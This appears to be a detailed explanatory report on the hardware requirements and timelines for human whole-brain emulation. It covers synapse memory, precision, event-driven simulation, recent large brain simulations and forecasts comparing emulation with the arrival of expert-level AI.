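| 16 | 340 TB | 1,020 TB | 1,700 TB |
| 32 | 680 TB | 1,360 TB | 2,720 TB |
| 64 | 1,360 TB | 2,040 TB | 4,760 TB |

An address identifies the neuron at the other end of a synapse. Cutting the weights from 64 bits to 5 makes them almost 13 times smaller, but makes the weights and addresses together only 2.6 times smaller. In every column, the addresses take more space than the values when precision is below 16 bits.

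A 32-bit address can distinguish only about 4.3 billion neurons, so numbering all 86 billion takes 37 bits. A program can use shorter addresses if it stores each synapse on the same chip as the receiving neuron. With 20,000 chips, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons, and 23 bits would be enough to pick one of them.

But the chip must also find the right synapses when a spike arrives from another chip. If a sending neuron has many targets on one chip, the program can store the sender's identity once, followed by a list of targets. If a neuron's 2,000 or so targets were scattered at random over 20,000 chips, almost every list would have a single entry, and the senders' identities would take up the space that the short addresses had saved. Putting densely connected neurons on the same chip therefore saves memory. Even an ideal code would need about 27 bits per synapse to record completely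 random wiring, more than five times the size of a 5-bit weight.

The number of synapses is as uncertain as the number of bits. Sandberg and Bostrom's count of 10^15 synapses is almost six times 170 trillion, so using it would increase the memory about as much as storing each weight in 30 bits instead of 5.

An emulation that learns needs more memory per synapse. The memo adds 16 bytes for this, which doubles the 2,720 TB in the table to about 5,400 TB. If real synapses work as Benna and Fusi's theory describes, each needs only a dozen coarse, linked chemical variables. These take about 46 bits, or less than 6 bytes, per synapse and would add about 980 TB to the table's figure.

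### Skipping the silent synapses

Most of the 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second update synapses that are not receiving a spike. If a synapse receives one spike per second, 9,999 of its 10,000 updates each second only continue a smooth recovery that the program could calculate all at once.

For example, suppose each spike uses up half of a synapse's available transmitter, which then refills with a time constant of 500 ms. If the next spike arrives one second later, the store has recovered to

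1 − 0.5 · exp(−1000/500) = 0.93

of its full amount. A clock-driven program reaches this value in 10,000 small steps. An event-driven program leaves the synapse alone until the second spike arrives, then evaluates the formula once.

The single large update also prevents rounding in FP16 from stopping the store's increase. A clock-driven program would add only 0.0001 to the starting value of 0.5 in the first 0.1 ms step, and FP16 would round the result back to 0.5.

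The memo estimates that handling one spike at one synapse takes about 100 operations, mostly to calculate exponentials. At one spike per second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 1.4 × 10^19. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10^17, because their voltages change continuously and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no exact solution that would let the program skip ahead. The total falls to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 95% of it for the neurons.

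This saving is much larger than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. They concluded that clock-driven and event-driven simulations would be about equally fast, but both programs they compared already processed synapses only when spikes arrived. Their event-driven program also updated neurons only when spikes arrived, which saves almost nothing because a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives a spike about every 0.1 ms. Processing synapses this way saves a lot, since a single synapse may go a whole second without a spike.

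A program can't ignore a synapse between spikes, because current flows into the cell after each spike and the program needs that current's value at every step. But currents that fade at the same rate can share a single running total in each compartment, because their sum fades at that rate too. The program then updates a few totals per compartment instead of thousands of separate currents. Synapses with unusual time courses would need their own totals.

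Once the synapses take little computation, the amount of dendritic detail determines how much arithmetic the emulation needs. The table varies only the neurons, keeping the same synapses and an average of one spike per second.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s, clock-driven synapses | FLOP/s, event-driven synapses | Neurons' share, event-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 2% |
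| 5 compartments | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 95% |
| 50 compartments | 1.7 × 10^19 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 99% |
| 350 compartments | 3.4 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | Over 99% |

Going from the simplest neurons to the most detailed multiplies the total computation by only 2.5 with clock-driven synapses, but by about 1,200 with event-driven ones. Dendrites therefore account for almost all the computation in a detailed event-driven simulation, which an engineer who had only used a clock-driven program might not expect.

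The total in the bottom row is probably too high, because it assumes every neuron needs 350 compartments. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), mentions a Japanese simulation of the cerebellum's 68 billion neurons. The rest of the brain has only about 18 billion. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with a few short dendrites. If the cerebellum's neurons needed only five compartments each, the total would fall from 2.1 × 10^19 to about 4.6 × 10^18.

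The average firing rate matters too, because at about 18 spikes per second the synapses in the five-compartment model would need as much computation as the neurons. The memo assumes that event-driven code runs less efficiently because it jumps around in memory, so it estimates an overall speed-up of 10- to 50-fold instead of the 44-fold that the operation counts suggest.

### Why arithmetic is often not the limit

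A processor has to fetch a number from memory before using it, and on modern chips fetching can take longer than the calculation. The table shows how many H100s, an AI processor made by NVIDIA, the five-compartment model would need. According to the memo, an H100 can perform 67 trillion FP32 operations per second, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move 3 terabytes of data per second.

| Task | H100s needed, clock-driven | H100s needed, event-driven |
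|---|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic in FP32 | 209,000 | 4,700 |
| Holding the synapses (16 bytes each) | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Moving the data at full speed | 9 million | 3,600 |

A clock-driven program has to read every synapse 10,000 times a second, which comes to 27 million terabytes per second. Reusing data already on the chip would reduce this traffic, but even a tenfold reduction would still leave a need for 900,000 processors. The saving in memory traffic is a stronger reason to use event-driven synapses than the saving in arithmetic.

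After the switch, moving data may still be a limit, although the memo treats memory capacity as the only one left. Spikes reach synapses stored in scattered parts of the memory, and the memo says that such irregular access may achieve only 10% to 30% of a chip's full speed. By the memo's figures, moving the data would then take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, about as many as are needed to store it. At three spikes per second, which the memo calls a more conservative average, moving the data would take up to 109,000.

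Storing the three values in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the number of H100s needed to hold the synapses from 34,000 to about 21,000. Lower precision may do little to reduce data movement, however, because memory chips deliver data in fixed blocks. If a spike needs one 2-byte weight from a 32-byte block, the chip still moves all 32 bytes. Smaller weights speed up the transfer only when the program needs several neighbouring ones at once.

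The memo's main estimate, 20,000 H100s for an emulation that learns, depends on deleting the weakest synapses, on the grounds that a minority of strong ones carry much of the signal. The memo suggests deleting 50% to 90% of synapses, which it says nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. The measurements from rat hippocampus allow a rough check. If strength is proportional to spine volume and the logarithm of volume has a standard deviation of 0.86, the weakest half of the synapses supply about 20% of the total strength, and the weakest 90% supply about 66%. Deleting half might be tolerable for a cell's average activity, but deleting 90% would remove most of its input. Either could erase memories stored in weak synapses. Without deletion, and with the learning variables stored in 32 bits, the memo's figures imply about 55,000 H100s.

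Communication between chips is a separate problem. At one spike per second each, 86 billion neurons fire about 8.6 million spikes in every 0.1 ms step. If the neurons were spread evenly over 20,000 chips, each chip would send about 430 spikes per step, and if the connections were random, each spike would have to reach about 1,900 other chips. Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't shorten the messages, because they identify only the neuron that fired.

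The memo assumes that all the chips must exchange spikes after every step, which leaves only 0.1 ms for each exchange if the emulation runs in real time. This is stricter than necessary because signals take time to travel along axons. If signals between neurons on different chips always took at least 1 ms to arrive, the chips could collect their spikes for ten steps and send them together.

These bottlenecks are getting worse relative to arithmetic. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, computing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, arithmetic becomes 243 times faster in ten years, while memory bandwidth grows about 10-fold and bandwidth between chips about 5-fold. They also compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which in 2004 had 10 TB of memory and performed 4.1 × 10^13 operations per second, with El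 Capitan in the United States, which has 5,400 TB and performs 1.74 × 10^18. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory and does arithmetic about 42,000 times as fast.

Neuromorphic chips reduce data movement by keeping synapses next to the circuits that use them. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system Zanichelli and colleagues mention, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five of them could hold a human brain's neurons, but its 170 trillion synapses would require over 1,300.

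### What low-precision chips offer

Much of the recent gain in chip speed comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of low-precision numbers at once. Artificial neural networks benefit because most of their work is such multiplication. In a spiking network, nearly all of the numbers in the blocks would be zero, so most of the multiplications would be wasted.

Suppose a million neurons each have 2,000 synapses within the group and fire once a second. About 100 of them fire in each 0.1 ms step, so an event-driven program adds about 200,000 weights per step. A matrix unit that treated the connections as a full table of a million rows and a million columns would perform 10^12 multiplications for the same result, 5 million times as many operations, but on an H100 the matrix units are only about eight times as fast as the ordinary circuits in FP16. Skipping empty blocks of the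 table would help somewhat, but connections in a brain rarely fall into full blocks.

This weakens Zanichelli and colleagues' conclusion that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s owned by the AI company xAI, could emulate a human brain. They credit the cluster with over 10^20 FP16 operations per second, but that speed depends on the chips' matrix units. The memo estimates that the ordinary circuits manage about 130 trillion FP16 operations per second on each chip, or 1.3 × 10^19 for the cluster. The clock-driven model would need slightly more than that, so the cluster would fall short even if every circuit were always busy and no chip ever waited for data.

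Matrix units could still be useful for the neurons. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron with branches, the small trained network that imitates a rat's layer 5 cell, needs about 16 million FLOP/s. If many cells shared the same parameters, a chip could process them together as one dense multiplication. Imitating 86 billion neurons this way would take 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which about 1,400 H100s could supply with their matrix units at full speed. Simulating 350 compartments per neuron on the ordinary circuits would take about 310,000 H100s in FP32. The imitation would have to work for human cells and for learning, which nobody has shown.

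The move towards low precision has sometimes reduced FP64 performance, which matters because many older brain simulators use FP64. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H100 performs about 34 trillion ordinary FP64 operations per second, while Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, performs about 1.3 trillion. Rubin, the 2026 generation, returns to about 33 trillion. For the five-compartment model with event-driven synapses, simulating the neurons alone in FP64 would need about 230,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, compared with about 9,000 H100s.

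Point neurons work well in FP32, so the loss of FP64 should do them little harm. It would be a serious problem for neurons with many compartments if they need FP64. This makes it more urgent to test FP32 in such models, which has not been done. A need for FP64 could change the number of chips required far more than the choice between 5-bit and 16-bit weights.

The newer chips help more through their memory than through their 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin each have 288 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80, so holding the 2,720 TB of synapses would take about 9,400 of them instead of 34,000 H100s. Rubin can also move about 22 TB of data per second, seven times as much as the H100. The 4-bit arithmetic adds little for the synapses, since a program can store weights in a few bits on any chip and convert them before adding them up.

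### Two very large simulations

In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University ran a model of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with four types of receptor on 14,012 GPUs. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, so the researchers estimated it from brain scans of a team member, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. One kind of scan gave the density of neurons in each cube, and another gave the probability of connections between cubes.

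The researchers tuned the model until its activity resembled brain scans taken during a visual task. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. Schons considers the match unsurprising for such a large model and so little test data. A brain scan also averages over huge numbers of neurons, so matching one is almost no evidence that individual neurons or their synapses were simulated correctly.

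The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and Schons reports that five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. He blames communication between the GPUs, which spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. The speeds fit this explanation. The researchers ran the model at 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. If the slowest run was the one with the most spikes, a fourfold increase in spikes less than doubled the running time. A straight line through the fastest and slowest runs suggests that a network with no spikes would still have run about 49 times slower than real time. Most of the time in the fastest run therefore went on work that didn't depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and coordinating the GPUs.

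Memory also limited the model. Each GPU had 16 GB, for a total of about 224 TB. Schons says the researchers cut the number of synapses to an average of about 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. This left just over 4 bytes of GPU memory per synapse. A model with 170 trillion synapses would have had about 1.3 bytes for each, too little to store a 32-bit address, which takes 4 bytes, let alone a weight.

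A second simulation modeled each neuron in detail. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a model of the whole mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had nearly 10 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate. The model left out long-term plasticity.

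| | Human-scale model | Mouse cortex model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | Nearly 10 million |
| Compartments per neuron | 1 | Hundreds |
| Synapses per neuron | About 600 | About 2,600 |
| Slower than real time by | 65 to 119 times | About 32 times |

*Computational characteristics and hardware implications of brain tissue simulations* warns that describing simulations only by their numbers of neurons and synapses hides fundamental differences in the hardware they need. The human-scale model has more than 8,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model. But if each mouse neuron had 350 compartments, the mouse model would have about 3.5 billion voltages to update, and the human-scale model would have only about 25 times as many.

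Small patches of cortex are easier to simulate. A model of one such patch, which Schöfmann and colleagues ran on AI processors, became a standard benchmark on which neuromorphic developers competed (Senk, 2026). Running it successfully shows that a machine can handle denser wiring than larger models have, but it doesn't test communication across tens of thousands of chips.

The Fugaku run suggests that estimates based on operation counts can be far too low for a detailed emulation. Simulating 86 billion neurons in real time at the same efficiency would require about 275,000 times the computing power the run used. Fugaku can perform over 4 × 10^17 operations per second, so if the run used most of the machine, the emulation would need about 10^23 operations per second. The earlier estimate for 350 compartments per neuron was 2.1 × 10^19. Part of the gap comes from the mouse neurons' extra ion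 channels, and much of the rest probably comes from processors waiting for data.

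## When could a human brain be emulated, and would it come before advanced AI?

Published forecasts put the first human brain emulation between the 2040s and the 2060s, with wide uncertainty. Several current forecasts put AI that outperforms human experts before 2030. The amount of biological detail an emulation needs could move its date by a decade or more, and arithmetic precision could move it by perhaps two years. Both affect the date only if computers are the last thing to be ready, and scanning and knowledge of neurons now seem to be further behind.

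### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a buyer could afford enough computing power for each level of detail. They used two price trends, in which the computing power a dollar bought grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The table gives their dates for a $1 million budget and a $1 billion "Manhattan project".

| Level | $1 million, slower trend | $1 million, faster trend | $1 billion, slower trend | $1 billion, faster trend |
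|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 2119 | 2063 | 2100 | 2052 |

Four of these dates have passed, three for level 4 and the earliest one for level 5. Actual prices fell more slowly than the faster trend predicted. In 2020, as Carlsmith noted, an NVIDIA V100 processor cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. The processors for a level 4 emulation would then have cost $100 million, not the $1 million predicted for 2019. The V100 reaches that speed only with its 16-bit matrix units. Its ordinary FP32 circuits are about seven times slower, and using them would have raised the cost to nearly $700 million. The slower trend predicted that price for about 2024, so it was slightly too pessimistic.

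Computers large enough to emulate a human brain now exist, but nobody has emulated one. The nearest attempt, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University, ran slowly, had too few synapses and relied on estimated wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for automated scanning, and concluded that human emulation should be possible before 2050 if level 5 is detailed enough. Schons now thinks the central problem is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters, because a 1980s computer could already simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, yet nobody has a good model of even the worm's 300 neurons.

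### Drawing the level of detail at random

Nobody knows which level of detail is right, so Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* treated the level as a random number. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it drew a level from a bell curve centred near electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level, then a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future course for computer prices. Together, these determined the year when the hardware became affordable.

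The program also drew dates for scanning and for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Serious work on scanning began at some point in the next 30 years and took about ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrived when the slowest of the three was ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

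In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% were before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of all runs, computers never became powerful enough.

Those shares depend heavily on the price data. With an older set of computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but neuroscience came last in 51% of cases and hardware in 32%. Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so it is better for exploring how its parts interact than for predicting a date.

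How much warning people would get before the first human brain emulation depends on whether hardware or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. If it is hardware, researchers will have emulated smaller animals first, and people will be able to watch the price of a human emulation fall. If it is neuroscience, the necessary computers may already be cheap, and a single discovery could make it possible to run hundreds of emulations for a million dollars after a long period of little apparent progress.

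### Estimates from 2026

Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that the first human one could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. Both depend on someone first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, which he thinks could take three to eight years. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

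He leaves the level of detail open and proposes spending about $100 million to record and scan several small brains, so that researchers can test which details improve a model. His list of necessary components includes hormones, some non-neuronal cells and changes in wiring, and he acknowledges that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular measurements. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not preserve anyone's memories. An emulation of a particular person would come later.

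The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, wrote in a May 2026 article that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. The article describes the survey that Schons led and one of the institute's researchers co-authored, so it isn't independent support for his dates.

A project to build a "digital twin" of the brain can have a different aim from emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if the model succeeds, it might predict brain recordings without being an emulation.

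### How many years is a factor of two worth?

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every d years, an emulation that costs F times as much becomes affordable later by

delay = d · log₂(F)

With d = 2, halving the numerical precision brings the date forward by at most two years, because it at most halves the computing requirements. Shorter numbers do not shrink the memory that records which neurons connect. A hundredfold increase in detail pushes the date back by 2 × 6.64 ≈ 13 years.

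Comparing two supercomputers gives a rough current value for d. Japan's Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $1 billion, according to Carlsmith. El Capitan, which cost about $600 million, reached 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024. Computing per dollar therefore rose about sevenfold in four years, or doubled every 1.4 years. But Fugaku's price included some development work. If the two machines had cost the same, d would be 1.9 years.

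Other parts of a computer improve more slowly. The table adds figures based on the growth rates Zanichelli and colleagues report for memory and communication. These rates measure performance, not performance per dollar, so the real delays could be longer.

| What limits the emulation | Doubling time | Saved by halving the cost | Lost if the cost rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 to 1.9 years | 1.4 to 1.9 years | 9 to 13 years |
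| Memory capacity | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 15 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| Bandwidth between chips | 4.1 years | 4.1 years | 27 years |

Numerical precision mainly affects memory. Storing three values per synapse in 16 bits each instead of 32 reduces the total from 2,720 to 1,700 terabytes, a factor of 1.6, which would bring emulation forward by about a year and a half. More dendritic detail mainly increases the arithmetic. With event-driven synapses, going from 5 to 350 compartments per neuron raises the total about 66-fold, which would delay emulation by 8 to 11 years.

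A project can also spend more money instead of waiting for better hardware. If a more detailed emulation needs 100 times as much computation, a budget 100 times larger would cover it immediately. Running the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed would reduce the computation needed per second by the same factor, but the machine would still need enough memory for every synapse.

### When the computer is not the last step

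The delay formula applies only while hardware is the slowest of the three steps. If affordable hardware arrived in 2040, a complete scan in 2050 and adequate neuron rules in 2055, emulation would come in 2055. Halving the precision would move the hardware date to 2038, and a hundredfold increase in detail would move it to 2053, but emulation would still come in 2055 either way.

Simulating neurons in more detail can cause a second delay. A model with more kinds of ion channels needs measurements of those channels, which makes the scan slower and the neuroscience harder. Increasing the precision of the arithmetic doesn't cause this delay because it requires no new measurements.

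Scanning is expensive mainly because brains are so large. As Schons recounts, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google Research has since released a program that reduces this correction work about 80-fold, which would lower its cost to between $90 million and $260 million.

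Another improvement is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to as much as 20 times its original size so that light microscopes can see individual synapses. Dyes can also mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue, which could supply some of the information about receptors and channels that electron microscopes don't show.

Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, even with automated correction. His forecast of tens of billions for a complete emulation therefore assumes that scanning will become much cheaper. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, the source of many of the earlier hardware figures, estimates only about $4 billion for an expansion-microscopy scan. But the scan would take 16,000 microscopes running for a year, and nobody has yet combined the fast optics assumed in that estimate with the necessary tissue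 preparation.

The past decline in mapping costs gives reason for caution about early dates. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 1986, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the price halved roughly every five years. A $1 billion human map would require a price of about one cent per neuron, which would take another 70 years at the same pace. A single 80-fold improvement would shorten that by more than 30 years, so the date depends on how often such large improvements happen.

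Recording activity is further behind. Microscopes can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce data almost a million times faster, and the methods that resolve single neurons can't reach most of the brain. Schons expects modellers will have to infer activity from structure and molecules, which he considers promising but speculative. The rules by which synapses change over weeks are even less certain.

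### Why some people wanted emulation first

In 2008, emulation looked like a way to build a human-level mind without first understanding intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation would require only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes. For example, if rhythms shared by many neurons help the brain bind ideas together, a correct simulation of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if the programmers didn't know about them. Emulation also had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

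They conceded that some understanding is necessary, because researchers must know what to measure and how to tell whether a model works. The worm's history supports this point, since a wiring map was not enough when modellers did not know what the animal's neuropeptides were doing. Machine learning has also removed much of emulation's advantage, because training can produce capable AI systems without anyone understanding how they work inside.

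Another attraction is that software can be copied. An employer could train one emulated engineer and then run a thousand copies. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that copyable brains could have immense economic effects.

For people worried about AI, the most important argument is that an emulated person would already have human values, while developers have to instil values in an AI system and may fail. One proposal is to copy a few trusted people and have them supervise AI development. Another is to make an emulated person gradually more intelligent until they become superintelligent. Schons started studying emulation partly because he hoped that brain data could help align AI with human values, but he says he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast.

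This argument requires an accurate emulation. Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood and judgement, so errors in the neuron model might do the same. An emulation assembled from many people's data might have broadly human values, but it would not be a particular person others had reason to trust. Even a perfect copy might change in a situation no human has faced. Supporters can reply that these are problems of degree, and that a slightly altered human mind may still be safer than an unfamiliar artificial one, though nobody can test that until an emulation exists.

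### The price of an emulated hour

The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 processors, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per processor-hour. An experienced professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation running at normal speed would cost 200 times as much. At five times normal speed, which the memo gives as the approximate limit, each hour of subjective work would still cost $8,000.

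If the emulation kept all its weak synapses and so needed 55,000 H100s, it would cost $110,000 an hour.

A 200-fold fall in price takes 7.6 doublings under the delay formula. Memory capacity is the main limit, and if the price per unit of memory fell as fast as capacity grew, the fall would take about 17 years. The emulation would then cost as much as a human professional, but it would still be competing with AI. According to the memo's calculations, the same 20,000 processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if future models are much larger.

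Precision affects how fast an emulation can run. Each processor would hold about 4.3 million neurons and would need 11 microseconds of FP16 arithmetic to advance them by one 0.1 ms step. Without counting communication time, that limits the emulation to about nine times normal speed. FP32 arithmetic would take about 22 microseconds per step, lowering the limit to between four and five times normal speed.

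The cost matters less for studying one human mind than for hiring thousands of emulated workers. The memo's objection to studying one mind this way is that researchers would probably not have an emulation until after they had built AI that could do most human work. An emulation programme might even bring such AI slightly sooner, since discoveries about the brain could help AI developers. The memo's estimate is about one day sooner for every $100 million spent, though this relies on a rough guess about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI.

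### Would AI arrive first?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that it will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

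Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November, so their methods have underestimated the pace of progress before.

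Other forecasters have also changed their dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical. A slowdown is also possible. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns.

Expert-level AI seems fairly likely to come before human brain emulation, even if these dates are wrong. If it came ten years later than Lifland's group expects, it would still arrive about ten years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. That emulation probably would not preserve a particular person. Emulation could come first if governments halted AI development for decades but let brain research continue. But a ban on advanced AI might also cover some of the tools that make scanning affordable.

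### How far could AI speed up emulation?

Schons expects AI to help a lot with some steps, such as tracing neurons, but doubts that it will shorten the whole project as much. Tissue has to absorb chemicals, microscopes have to collect light, and many steps can't begin until earlier ones have succeeded. If emulation required 8 years of analysis and design and 12 years of laboratory work, AI that did the analysis and design a hundred times faster would only cut the total from 20 years to about 12.

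More equipment can also speed up laboratory work. Twelve times as many microscopes could finish a one-year scan in a month, but preparing the tissue would still take several weeks, and neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. The memo concludes that superintelligent AI could produce a human emulation in about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically in a year or more.

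That estimate seems more useful as a lower limit than as a forecast. It assumes that researchers have about $10 billion of equipment and that the first full attempts mostly succeed. The scan destroys the brain, so if researchers later find they needed data on another protein, they have to start again with another brain. Checking that an emulated mouse learns normally over six months requires observing real mice for six months, and a cautious team would want to repeat this in monkeys.

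The most likely way to get a human brain emulation before 2040 may therefore be for advanced AI to arrive first and help build it. In that case, emulation would not be an alternative route to advanced AI, but it might still be worth having for medicine, for research or for people who want to be emulated.

### Matching a brain's abilities

Matching a brain's abilities without copying its parts probably takes much less computation than emulating it. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, if someone can create suitable software. The five-compartment emulation with event-driven synapses needs about 320 times as much.

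The hardware difference is larger than 320-fold. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with its matrix units, which suit artificial networks but are of little use for emulation. The emulation's arithmetic alone would require about 4,700 H100s, and storing its synapses would require even more.

Carlsmith reached his figure by comparing several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling well enough to perform tasks, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another starts with the computation artificial systems use to approximate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. None gives the minimum computation needed to perform the brain's tasks, since there may be more efficient ways to perform them than the brain's.

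The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought such estimates into AI forecasting by extending trends in computer performance to the date when hardware would be equivalent to a brain. But a powerful computer is useless without the right software. The supercomputer Fugaku was already well above 10^15 FLOP/s in 2020, and it did not think like a person.

Machine learning offered a way to include the software. Training uses computing power and data to produce a program that nobody could write by hand, but it takes far more computation than running that program. One image-recognition network needed about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and 10^19 to train. Carlsmith wrote his report partly for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was using estimates of the brain's computing power as one input to investigate when developers could afford to train various AI systems.

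Suppose a system running at 10^15 FLOP/s could learn as efficiently as a person and needed 10^9 seconds of experience, or about 32 years. Training it would take 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations. Ten thousand H100s could do this in 28 hours with FP16 matrix units, or in 17 days with ordinary FP32 circuits. If the system learned one-thousandth as efficiently, training would take a thousand times longer.

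As this example shows, a FLOP count means little without a stated precision. Carlsmith defines a FLOP as one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers, which can be in a short or long format. The table shows how many H100s it takes to supply 10^15 FLOP/s in each format.

| Kind of operation | Speed of one H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary circuits | 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 29 |
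| FP32, ordinary circuits | 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 15 |
| FP16, matrix units | About 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| FP8, matrix units | About 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.5 |

The first row requires almost 60 times as many chips as the last. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, switching between those two formats would move a Moravec-style forecast by nearly 12 years. The lower rows are the better guide to when computers could match the brain's abilities, since large AI models already work well in 16 bits or fewer. The FP32 row is a closer guide for emulation, but it may be too optimistic if neurons with many compartments turn out to need FP64.

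The leading forecasts now depend much less on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate how much computation it will take to automate programming at an AI company: extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives the company's engineers, or the company's revenue. All three start from measurements of existing AI systems, so a better estimate of how precisely neurons compute would barely change these forecasts.
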